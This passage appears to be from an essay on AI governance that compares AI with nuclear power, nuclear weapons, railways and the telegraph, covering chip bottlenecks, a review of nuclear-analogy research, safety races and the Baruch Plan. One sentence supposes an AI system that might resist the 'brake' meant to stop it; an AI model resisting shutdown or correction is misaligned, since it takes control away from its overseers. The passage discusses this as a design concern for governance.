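People who think railways and electricity were not dangerous enough to compare with AI often choose nuclear technology instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of them wrongly choose nuclear weapons, when the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI is nuclear power. Countries raced to build weapons, but they did not race to build unsafe power stations, because the harm from an accident would fall mainly at home and the public would turn against the industry. Some harm can still fall abroad, as it did when fallout from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 reached much of Europe.

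The comparison also matters for whether governments could keep dangerous AI scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Aguirre thinks the specialised chips are a bottleneck. He has a point about building the largest systems, but unlike uranium, a finished model is a file that people can copy.

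Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers use the comparison to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to learn which policies failed, and to show that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before. These uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Critics often dismiss such work because AI differs so much from nuclear technology, in that it has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and it is hard to detect. Hatz found that this criticism misses much of what the comparison is for.

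Some of the lessons are discouraging. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later infiltrated the American bomb project. Toby Ord, one researcher in the review, concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrecy will not keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it. Another group modelled races between AI developers and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk if it encourages them to release less mature systems sooner. In a milder parallel, better brakes made it practical to run faster trains.

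Hatz's finding also weakens the argument from difference, at least when people use it to dismiss railways and electricity altogether. The argument shows that the good outcome may not be repeated, but we can still learn from the details. For example, a train cannot resist its brakes, which suggests that a brake for AI would also need to work on a system that might resist it.

The largest nuclear proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed for political reasons. Nations would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons came only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes an easier case from the age of railways, the International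 Telegraph Union, which states founded in Paris in 1865. Telegrams had to cross borders, so every member gained immediately from common rules, and none had to give up a lead over the others.
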